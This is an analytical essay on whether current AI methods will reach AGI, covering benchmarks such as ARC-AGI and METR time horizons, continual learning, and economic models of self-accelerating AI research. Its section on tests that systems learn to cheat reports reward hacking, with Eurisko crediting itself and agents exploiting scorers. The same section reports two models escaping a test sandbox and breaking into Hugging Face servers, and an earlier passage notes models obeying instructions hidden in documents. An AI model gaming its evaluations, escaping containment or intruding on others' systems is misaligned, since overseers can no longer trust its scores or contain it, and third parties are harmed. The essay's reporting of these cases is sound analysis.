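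Genewein and colleagues agree that scaling up pretraining alone would not produce AGI. They think current methods might still produce it if other components are added, but they list several faults that may be harder to remove. Models make things up partly because their training text carries no label for how certain each statement is. Models also sometimes follow instructions hidden in a document they were only supposed to read, and this may be unavoidable in a system that predicts text well. Both faults have become less common in newer models, but nobody knows whether that will continue.

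### Puzzles without instructions

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, made a more specific prediction in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that developers can make a system skilled at any known task with enough training data, so a test of intelligence should use tasks the system has not seen. His ARC-AGI puzzles show a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles fairly easy, but language models did very badly on them for years.

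| Version | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | About 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 98% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Below 10% for every public system (March 2025) | 84.6% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

The competition entry that solved 24% of ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 had a very small computing budget. Much of the later gain came from letting models reason for longer on each puzzle, which fits Chollet's view that pretraining alone would not be enough.

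ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games that have no instructions, so a player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, put the best AI score at about half a per cent around the launch in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, about half of what Astra scored in September.

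Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% came on the same day but used different harnesses, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. The harness for the higher score had memory-management features designed by OpenAI. ARC Prize uses the lower score to compare Astra with other companies' models, because all of them are tested with the same standard harness. The 37-point difference therefore reflects the change of harness rather than progress over time, and it would be a mistake to plot 0.5% and 99.9% on one line.

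The higher score is fair for practical purposes, because a company using the system can use the better harness too. But someone like Steven Byrnes, who thinks language models lack a core ability to learn, would want to know how much of the score comes from the harness. Even the lower score is a very large gain in six months, and is hard to reconcile with the claim that these models can only repeat what they have seen. It is weaker evidence about much longer problems, because each game is small and people finish it fairly quickly.

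### Long tasks and reliable ones

In talks in 2023, Yann LeCun argued that language models would fail at long tasks because their errors accumulate. If a model errs at each step with probability e and cannot recover, it completes n steps with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With a 1% chance of error per step, it completes 100 steps 37% of the time and 500 steps less than 1% of the time.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures something close to this. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes at a given success rate. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 50% horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 214 minutes for GPT-5, both from 2025. The horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus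 4.6 in February 2026.

Errors do not accumulate in the way LeCun expected. His formula assumes that a system cannot recover from an error, but today's systems run tests, detect failures and fix them.

METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, published in December 2025, were a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. If errors came at a constant rate, as in LeCun's formula, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon (log 0.8 / log 0.5 ≈ 0.32), roughly an hour and a half. It was actually about a tenth, which suggests that the system was unreliable even on some quite short tasks, for reasons that had little to do with their length.

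Many jobs require a success rate far above 80%. On the type of curve that METR fits, each halving of the task's length multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. Opus 4.5 needed about 3.4 halvings to go from even odds (50%) to four to one (80%). Reaching 99 to one (99%) would take 11.3, which leaves a task of about seven seconds. The curve isn't reliable that far from the data, but it shows that a long 50% horizon is of little use as a guide for an employer who needs the work to be right nearly every time.

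The 80% horizon is also growing, doubling about every 4.2 months according to a May 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute. At that rate, it would go from 27 minutes to a 40-hour working week in about 27 months, or by early 2028.

It is hard to tell whether this growth has continued, because METR's newest estimates are unreliable. In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and could say only that its 50% horizon was at least 16 hours. METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and it warned that its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust. When a system completes nearly all the tasks, there are few failures to fit the curve to, so one or two different results could change the estimate by many hours.

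In March 2026 METR changed its statistical model, which cut recent time-horizon estimates by up to 20%. If the horizon doubles every four months, a 20% cut sets the trend back by only a little under six weeks. The lack of long tasks is a bigger problem, because without them researchers can no longer tell from METR's series whether progress has slowed or is still rapid.

### Learning on the job

A new employee learns for months, but a language model's weights normally stay fixed after its release. What it learns during a job has to fit into its context, the limited amount of text it can consider at once. One reason laboratories do not keep training it is catastrophic forgetting, which McCloskey and Cohen described in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1989). They trained a small network to add one to other numbers and then to add two, and it quickly lost the ability to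 do the first task as it learned the second.

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave language models' inability to keep learning from experience as his main reason for expecting AGI later than many people in the industry do. He compared using a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one mistake and giving the next pupil written notes on what went wrong. He argued that this would not work, however good the notes were.

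Current systems rely on notes. They save what they find out, search it later, and put the relevant parts back into the context. Genewein and colleagues say that some people already call this continual learning, but they describe learning beyond the length of the context as a large open problem. Notes probably work well if a job mostly requires facts, such as which customers pay late. They work less well for skills that people find hard to put into words.

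No accepted test measures how far a system can get in this way over several weeks. ARC-AGI-3 tests learning within one short game. Astra's higher score with the OpenAI harness suggests that better handling of memory can help a lot in a game that short, but it doesn't show whether the same approach would replace a year's experience. Systems have made the least progress on this obstacle of the six, and it is the one that would stop the invented laboratory of 2028 from reaching AGI.

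### Tests that systems learn to cheat

Much of this evidence comes from tests, so it matters whether the systems pass them by doing the intended task. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues warned that an AI system might score well without doing what its designers wanted. Their example was a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess, and so switches off its camera.

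Ten years later the problem is more serious. In July 2026 two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, got out of the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026) describes this as the models trying to cheat on the test without being told to. METR investigated and thought the models were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

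Genewein and colleagues doubt that such cases are isolated accidents. They describe a pattern in which a group of agents has a goal, an automatic scorer and a lot of computing power. When ordinary approaches fail, the agents try unusual ones, and some of these score well in ways the scorer's designers never thought of. More computing power makes the agents more likely to find such approaches.

Faulty tests can also mislead without any hacking. *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year. But in February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions, and that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

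That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the set. A programmer who solved every problem correctly but had never seen the expected answers might therefore score about 84%. A score close to 100% probably reflects some memory of the answers as well as skill, though the rise to 84% could still come mostly from improved skill.

Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) likewise concludes that AI capabilities are advancing faster than people can measure them. This could eventually slow progress, because laboratories use scores to decide which changes to keep. Once a system does work that no person can check, it is unclear what a good score would mean.

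### Seven bottlenecks and what might counter them

Genewein and colleagues list several of these obstacles in a table of bottlenecks, pairing each with factors that might counter it. Their table concerns the path from AGI to superintelligence, but most of it also applies before AGI. The version below adds a third column on what each factor would need in order to work.

| Bottleneck | What might counter it | What the counter needs |
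|---|---|---|
| Data wall: too little good training data | Synthetic data, simulations, trial and error, methods that need less data | Computing and a reliable checker |
| Demand for money, chips and energy grows too fast | Income from AI, better efficiency, more infrastructure | Customers who pay enough |
| Neural networks are not sufficient | Extensions of today's methods, or a new paradigm, with AI helping in the search | New ideas and time to test them |
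| Research gets harder | AI researchers that choose better experiments and run more cheaply | Computing for the experiments |
| Abstraction barrier: AI cannot form new concepts | Large groups of AI systems, learning from raw experience | Computing and contact with the physical world |
| Evaluation problem: no good tests of superhuman work | AI that writes tests and helps human judges | A way to check the AI's own judgement |
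| Deliberate slowdown | Economic and political pressure, international competition | Governments and companies that put speed first |

Genewein and colleagues leave open whether each bottleneck would cause a plateau of some years or only slow progress, and they expect the answer to change as AI systems improve.

The bottlenecks are also less independent than they look in a table. Laboratories work around them by generating data, running simulations, operating groups of agents and testing new ideas, all of which require buying a lot of computing. While money is plentiful, laboratories can spend it on whichever bottleneck is worst, which is roughly how they dealt with the shortage of text. If money ran short after a disappointment, several of these workarounds would weaken at once, and an obstacle that laboratories had avoided might then stop them.

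### The abstraction barrier

The abstraction barrier is the most philosophical of the seven. Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the DeepMind report, proposed that computation alone cannot discover truly new concepts, because that takes an agent that has experience and connects symbols to the physical world. Language models learn concepts such as force and cause from text by people who have already made that connection. The models can combine these concepts with superhuman speed and memory, but may be unable to add new ones.

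Genewein and colleagues illustrate the idea with a thought experiment. Suppose a laboratory trains a modern model on as much text as today's models use, but the text contains only the science known before Newton. It therefore leaves out calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics.

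If this is right, rapid gains on tests mostly show that AI is learning what people already know, and they should slow as it nears the limits of that knowledge. To go further, a system would have to form new concepts from raw observations and test them by experiment. It would have to wait for chemical reactions to finish, and biologists cannot simulate a new organism precisely enough to avoid growing it. Progress might then be only as fast as ordinary empirical science.

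The thought experiment is less convincing than it first appears, because no single person got from the physics of 1650 to general relativity either. It took thousands of people more than 250 years, with steadily better instruments. A fairer comparison would give the model telescopes, laboratories and many generations of successors, and it is much less obvious that it would then fail. The example is also weak evidence about whether a model could come up with one modest new concept, which is all that most scientists contribute.

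The mathematical results of 2026 don't settle whether the barrier is real, because a system can prove a famous conjecture by combining known ideas in a new way, as mathematicians often do. If AI systems began to introduce definitions that mathematicians found useful and adopted, that would be stronger evidence against the barrier. Even if the barrier is real, Genewein and colleagues think that large groups of AI systems could get well beyond the human level, so it may not prevent AGI.

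### What the sceptics can point to

Many AI researchers doubt that current methods will lead to AGI. The *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, included a survey of 475 people, about two thirds of them academics. Of those asked, 76% thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

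This is a large majority, but the respondents were not a random sample, and the question was ambiguous. Reasoning models were only a few months old in early 2025. Some respondents may have counted them as a current approach, while others probably took the question to mean larger pretraining runs, and Genewein and colleagues agree with the majority about those. The survey also asked about reaching AGI, not about whether AI would keep improving, so someone could have answered "very unlikely" and still expected all the progress of the next 18 months.

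The most recent sceptical evidence comes from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that asks a panel of experts every five years to assess the field. Its third report appeared on 10 November 2026. As Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, summarises it, the panel thinks that:

- Scaling, or building AI with ever more computing and data, powered the main advances of the past five years.
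- New, high-quality data is running short, and computing for the most advanced models costs too much.
- The next phase will depend on better algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.
- The economic benefits do not yet show up in national statistics or company returns. In the panel's words, "AI is not yet paying its way".

Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired the 12-member panel, which included Peter Norvig, who had argued in 2023 that AGI was already here. Its members therefore can't be dismissed as outsiders or habitual critics.

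The panel expects a change of method and does not forecast a stall, so the headline about scaling reaching its limits is incomplete. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the panel's 12 main conclusions. The first is that the constraints on scaling are "shifting the frontier toward reasoning and inference-time compute", the computing a model uses while it answers. The last is that the pace of the past five years is unprecedented and that, if it continues, the next five should surprise people just as much.

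### A steady rise on the index

A stall should be visible in broad measures of ability. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index, using a method similar to comparing students who sat different exams. It estimates each AI system's ability and each test's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the scores. The index can therefore keep rising after systems have mastered the older tests, as long as somebody writes harder ones.

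Epoch AI's index shows no sign of stagnation or a slowdown. The best system scored 125.8 in March 2023 (GPT-4), 142.3 in December 2024 (o1) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). The top score rose by 16.5 points in the first 21 months and by almost 25 in the next 21, a period that began in the month when Sutskever announced the end of pretraining as people knew it.

The index has the faults of its tests, including any answers that the models had seen in training. A point on it has no fixed meaning outside the tests, so 14 points a year could be a large gain in usefulness one year and a small one the next. The first-step fallacy is also a warning about this kind of evidence, a steady and well-measured rise.

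### From test scores to real work

One response to this objection is that language models keep working when they are applied to a wider range of subjects, which the early translation programs and SHRDLU did not. The same basic method now produces systems that write software, prove theorems and answer questions about law. If this progress did not lead toward general intelligence, one would expect each new subject to need its own method and a lot of hand-written knowledge.

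The results are still very uneven. Mint's *The AI World Order, and India's place in it* cites several examples from Stanford's 2026 AI Index. Systems that perform at gold-medal level in mathematics competitions read an ordinary clock correctly only about half the time. Robots succeed at about 89% of tasks in simulation but only 12% in real homes. The index also reports that agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, fail about one time in three.

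The best comparison for office work comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks without help.

| Length of task for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR found a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in March. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the real tasks that take a person two to four hours. The systems come from different companies, and OpenAI and METR estimate human time differently, so the two results can be compared only roughly. But a gap this large suggests that success on METR's tasks, which are self-contained and easy to score, carries over only partly to work inside a company.

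Success rates also vary with the kind of work. OpenAI puts them at 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The last figure is low for systems that do so well on public programming tests.

However, performance on real work is also improving quickly. The agents did better in October on tasks of four to eight hours than in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they complete 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months. These are a company's estimates of its own product, but they are hard to explain if the agents only got better at taking tests. The first-step objection is a good reason to discount the level of the test scores, since performance on real work lags well behind them, but a weaker reason to discount their upward trend, at least for work on a computer.

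## Whether AI-run research speeds itself up or fades

AI agents already complete some real research tasks without help. As they do more of the work of improving AI, the supply of research grows, but the remaining improvements get harder to find. Progress compounds only if the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

### How long each doubling takes

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), illustrates this with a toy example in which AI systems running on a fixed stock of chips do all the research. At first, one system writes one paper a month. It takes two papers to double the software's efficiency, and the same chips can then run two systems.

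Progress speeds up if each doubling of the number of systems takes less than twice as much work as the last, and fades if it takes more. Suppose each system writes one paper a month. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, two systems need three months for the first and four systems need four and a half months for the second, so progress fades. If one system starts instead, and the doublings take two, three and four and a half papers, they last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Progress then speeds up even though each doubling takes more work, and if the pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months.

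The general version needs only two quantities. A is the level of the software, or how much research a fixed stock of chips can do in a month, and R is all the research done so far. The model assumes that

A = R^r

where r, the returns to research, is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. The time per doubling follows in four steps:

1. To double A, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
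2. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before.
3. After each doubling, the systems do research twice as fast.
4. So each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. The table shows one case with r above 1 and one with r below 1. Both start with a doubling time of six months, which is roughly Eth and Davidson's estimate of the recent pace.

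| | r = 0.7 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Research needed, compared with the last doubling | 2.7 times | 1.8 times |
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 8 months | 5.3 months |
| Third | 11 months | 4.8 months |
| Fourth | 15 months | 4.2 months |
| Time to a 16-fold improvement | 40 months | 20 months |

With r = 1.2, the doublings would become infinitely fast after about 55 months, although r would have to fall before then as the software approached physical limits. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes longer than the last, but the doublings never stop, so progress slows without stagnating. After ten years the software has doubled about seven times and is about 125 times as good, compared with about a million times as good if it had kept doubling every six months.

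A loop that fades can also produce rapid progress at first. Eth and Davidson suppose that full automation initially cuts software's doubling time to one month. With r = 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year.

### Harder ideas don't settle the matter

Economists have good evidence that ideas get harder to find. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. People often cite this result as a reason to expect that AI research will fade too.

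But it doesn't imply that r is below 1. Chip density doubled roughly 20 times in the period they studied, while research effort doubled only about four times, so r was around 5. Eth and Davidson give about the same figure for graphics chips. If chips could have done all the research on chips, progress would have sped up, even though each doubling was harder than the last. But r varies widely between fields. For productivity in the US economy as a whole, the data of Bloom and colleagues imply an r of only about a third.

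Some of the confusion comes from a similar number with the same threshold of 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Bloom and colleagues for the finding that growth in traditional industries does not sustain itself, because this number is well below 1. It measures the effect of past ideas on new ones when the number of researchers stays fixed. The loop in AI is different because better software also adds researchers.

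### Estimates of r

Before AI does any of the work, researchers can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of human research effort. Eth and Davidson collect estimates that Epoch AI made this way for several fields.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data efficiency) | 1.6 |
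| Boolean satisfiability (a kind of logic problem) | 3.5 |

They consider image recognition the most relevant of these, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. They argue that r should be higher for AI as a whole. Improvements made after training multiply the gains from better training, which might raise r by up to a factor of two, and new abilities that a measure of efficiency misses might raise it by up to another factor of two. Their best guess is therefore 1 to 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with no new chips, so the range spans the threshold.

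These adjustments are judgements, not measurements, and they are larger than the distance between most of the estimates and 1. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with a median of 1.2. If r is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range on a logarithmic scale, the chance that it exceeds 1 is 58%. Davidson and Houlden put the chance that AI-run research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one at about 60%. Odds only slightly better than even are weak support for confident claims on either side.

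Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, conclude that estimates of r rest on weak data and badly specified models, and that the evidence for r being above 1 is suggestive but very uncertain. For example, Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold a year for how fast algorithms improve across the whole process of building a model. If research effort triples each year, r is 1.1 at the lower figure (log 3.5 / log 3) and 2.1 at the higher one (log 10 / log 3).

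Even if r is above 1, the speed-up could be slow, because a million AI researchers would get in each other's way more than a thousand people do. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* applies this point to the simple model. The historical growth rates already include some crowding among human researchers, so crowding of the same kind affects how fast the loop speeds up but not whether it does. Suppose r is 1.2 and doubling the number of researchers adds only 41% to the pace of research. The doublings then take 6, 5.7, 5.3 and 5.0 months, and they become infinitely fast after about nine years instead of under five.

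The wider economy could help AI research speed itself up. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a second loop, in which AI raises economic output and the extra output pays for more research. In the paper's simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation of other sectors lead to a mathematical singularity within six years. An attempt at artificial general intelligence that fell short would probably not fully automate software research.

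### Experiments need chips

All the historical estimates come from years when computing power was growing fast. More chips let researchers run more experiments, so some of the progress that these estimates attribute to researchers may have come from the added chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing for experiments and the rest for the final training runs of its models.

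Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers, and AI adds the equivalent of 99,000 more but no more chips. If every idea needs its own experiment, the researchers have to wait for chips, and progress is no faster than before. A milder assumption is that labour and computing matter in proportion to what the laboratory spends on them. If a third of the money goes to researchers, roughly the share in one estimate of the cost of training models, 100 times the labour gives 4.6 times as much research (the cube root of 100).

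In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on four AI companies to test which assumption is closer to the truth. In one version of their model, researchers could easily make up for a shortage of computing. In another, which accounted for experiments growing with the size of the leading models, they could hardly do so at all. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill co-wrote, calls these results inconclusive.

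The two versions differ on whether better software lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips. If an algorithm halves the computing power needed for training, those chips can run twice as many experiments of the old size. Researchers who can learn what they need from them will not run short of computing power. But if an experiment has to be nearly as large as the biggest current model, the savings go into larger experiments, and the number of experiments stays the same.

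Eth and Davidson list several ways in which AI researchers might get by:

- They could run small experiments and extrapolate. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing.
- They could find bugs before starting an experiment and stop it as soon as the result is clear.
- They could work on prompts, on the software around a model, and on short additional training, all of which need fairly little computing.

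Extrapolation works less well if the best ideas only help at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI* (2025) that algorithms for pretraining improved about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the leading models but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing used for training. If T stays at 10 and A rises from 5 to 10, capability doubles from 50 to 100. After that, better algorithms add nothing unless T also rises.

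That would be very bad for a loop with fixed hardware. But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a less gloomy explanation, that researchers had no reason to look for algorithms suited to fixed hardware while hardware kept growing. If the supply of new chips stopped, they would have a strong reason to look.

Training time is a smaller problem. A leading model can take months to train, so a loop that needs a new model at each step cannot repeat every week. However, a laboratory can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. Eth and Davidson give the example of a 30-fold gain, which could cut training time to a third and still allow a tenfold increase in the model's effective computing power. They expect retraining to delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

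### A fading loop with more chips

In the simple model, if r is below 1 but the number of chips keeps growing, software growth no longer fades to nothing. It settles at r/(1 − r) times the growth rate of computing. With r = 0.7, software doubles 2.3 times for each doubling of computing. The table assumes that AI does all the research and that the extra chips run both more systems and more experiments.

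| Growth in computing | Eventual doubling time, r = 0.5 | Eventual doubling time, r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold a year | 7 months | 3 months |
| 1.5-fold a year | 21 months | 9 months |
| None | Gets longer for ever | Gets longer for ever |

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that world AI computing capacity has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. If this continued, fully automated research with r = 0.7 would eventually double software every three months, twice as fast as now, without any explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) also rely on growing inputs in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They estimate that the world's AI cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive labour, so total research effort should grow far faster once AI supplies a large share of it.

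So whether r is above or below 1 may matter less than people think. It matters a great deal if a disappointment stops laboratories from buying chips, because then only a loop with r above 1 keeps its pace. But if they keep buying, even a fairly weak loop gives rapid progress for as long as the purchases last.

### Eurisko, a program that revised its own rules

Around 1980, before he began Cyc, Douglas Lenat built Eurisko, a program designed to improve the way it made improvements. It worked with heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "look at extreme cases". It stored its heuristics in the same form as the ideas they worked on, so it could apply them to each other. It tracked which ones had been useful, altered them and combined them into new ones.

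Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a science-fiction war game. Players in a 1981 tournament each designed a fleet on a budget of a trillion credits. Most chose a balanced fleet, but Eurisko found that nearly a hundred slow, heavily armed ships would do better, and Lenat won with them. The organisers changed the rules the following year, and he won again with a new Eurisko design. He gave himself about 60% of the credit and the program 40%, because he had gone through its results each morning and steered it away from bad ideas.

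Good new heuristics then became rarer, and some of the new ones only exploited the scoring. One searched for valuable discoveries and added its own name to the list of discoverers, which raised its rating. This is an early case of the cheating that is now a problem in tests of language models.

Lenat and John Seely Brown explained the stall in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984). AM, an earlier program of Lenat's, had rediscovered much of elementary mathematics by making small changes to short programs in the language Lisp. Lenat and Brown concluded that AM had worked largely because Lisp is so close to mathematics that a small change to a short Lisp program often produces another meaningful mathematical idea. Heuristics are longer and more complicated, and a small change to the Lisp code for one usually produces nonsense. Eurisko could revise its heuristics, but Lenat first had to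 invent a language in which they were short, so that changes to them made sense more often.

In terms of the simple model, r began high and fell as Eurisko used up the changes that its language made easy. Anyone who measured r in the first few weeks would have been far too optimistic. The case shows that r can change for reasons that early results do not reveal, but it is weak evidence of r's value today. Language models have largely escaped Eurisko's problem because the changes they suggest to a program usually make sense. They may still face a similar problem if useful changes require concepts that people have not written about.

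### A system that does part of the research

Most of these calculations assume that AI does all the research, but a failed attempt at AGI would probably leave some of it to people. Suppose that making software 1% better increases research by only s%, because people do the rest and their number is fixed. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − s) times as long as the last, and the loop speeds up only if r × s is greater than 1. With r = 1.2, the software would set off an explosion if it did all the research (s = 1), but with s = 0.5, successive doublings take 6, 7.6, 9.5 and 12 months.

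Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of this partial loop from data on current systems. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

- **The return to research.** They put this at about 1, since algorithms and research effort have both grown about threefold a year.
- **The effect of better algorithms on capability.** On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points, which corresponds to a value of 6.5 in their formula.
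- **The effect of capability on research effort.** Nobody has measured this well.

Given the first two values, the third has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, so a model that scores one point higher on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least that much. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Studies from that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, so the loop would have a little over half the strength it needs. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very probably too high, which would make the loop weaker still.

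This is the best available estimate, but it depends heavily on its inputs. The table shows how strong the loop would be with other figures they cite, including the gains of 1.4 to 2 times that technical workers reported in a METR survey.

| Gain in productivity over 16 points | Algorithms improve threefold a year | Algorithms improve tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
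| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only one of the six combinations is above 1, and it requires both the doubtful fourfold gain and the fastest estimate of algorithmic progress. So the loop probably does not sustain itself yet. But the 9% is an average, and the condition depends on today's return. If most of the productivity gain came with the last few models, the current return could already be above 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising.

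Two of them, both researchers at METR, made the same point more cautiously in an informal note published by METR (2026), which does not necessarily reflect the organisation's view. They call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

An outsider could also mistake fast progress for self-amplifying progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the feedback separately from the basic productivity of research, and finds that higher productivity can speed up progress without making it self-amplifying. Progress can also become self-amplifying before the acceleration is visible. In a version of the model with several organisations, if they share their improvements, progress can be self-amplifying across the field even when it is not within any single organisation. One laboratory's failed system could therefore strengthen the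 feedback for its competitors, if they can use it or copy its methods.

### Low-hanging fruit

Feedback can also be strong for a while and then stop. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that picks apples. Suppose an orchard has 1,000 apples, and the robot can reach 300 of them. On the first day it picks all 300, far more than any person could, and on the second day it can't reach any of those left. A taller robot would reach more apples, so the feedback continues only if the 300 apples help somebody build one.

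Some parts of AI research can only be improved up to a fixed limit. If the code that runs a model on its chips is 50% efficient, perfect code can only double the speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to do best at improvements like this, which are easy to check, and less well at designing new kinds of model. If the easily checked work accounts for half the cost of training, and AI reduces that half to nothing, the total cost falls by half and then stops falling. They call a limited burst of progress like this a growth spurt.

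Some evidence comes from a public contest in which volunteers compete to train a small language model called NanoGPT as quickly as possible. In total, 82 improvements have made the training 33 times as fast. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, METR estimated that a person needs about 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500, for each 1% of extra speed. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, enough to pay people for about four such improvements, but the models made only small contributions. They started with code that people had already improved 78 times, so most of the easy improvements had been made, but laboratories also work on well-optimised code.

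### What laboratories report about themselves

Most evidence on how much research AI does comes from the companies that sell AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a move from people writing all the code, to chatbots supplying short pieces, to agents writing whole files. Willison (2026) reproduces a chart of the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI. The table gives these and other figures, all self-reported.

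| Company | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lines of code merged per engineer per day | About eightfold from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 |
| Anthropic | Research decisions in which the model did better than a person | 50% for models from 2025, 64% in April 2026 |
| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August |
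| OpenAI | Share of research computing used by internal coding agents | 100-fold increase in six months, as of July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Daily AI spending of the median researcher | Close to $0 in February 2026, about $600 in late August |

The increases are too large to dismiss as exaggeration. Spending $600 a day comes to about $150,000 in a working year, and a company is unlikely to pay that for something it doesn't find useful. But most rows in the table measure activity or cost, and only the second compares the quality of the work with a person's. Anthropic's figure of 26% has two further weaknesses, since the company used its own models to make the ratings and Claude worked under human supervision even where it led.

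Anthropic also reported that it had not seen a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. This is more informative than the other figures, because an AI company has little reason to understate its progress. If eight times as much code less than doubled the pace, each doubling of code increased the pace by less than 26% on average. The figures don't cover exactly the same period, and lines of code are a poor measure of research, but one would expect this gap if writing code were no longer the main constraint.

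An independent test suggests that s can stay well below 1 even when AI writes all the code. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A check on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result. Two papers are a tiny sample, and stronger models have come out since. Still, one would expect a useful but incomplete system to fail in roughly this way.

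Laboratories could measure the strength of the loop more directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly giving some teams more researchers and others more computing, then comparing how much each achieves. They admit this would be expensive. It would be much cheaper to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the people, with twice the chips, and with both.

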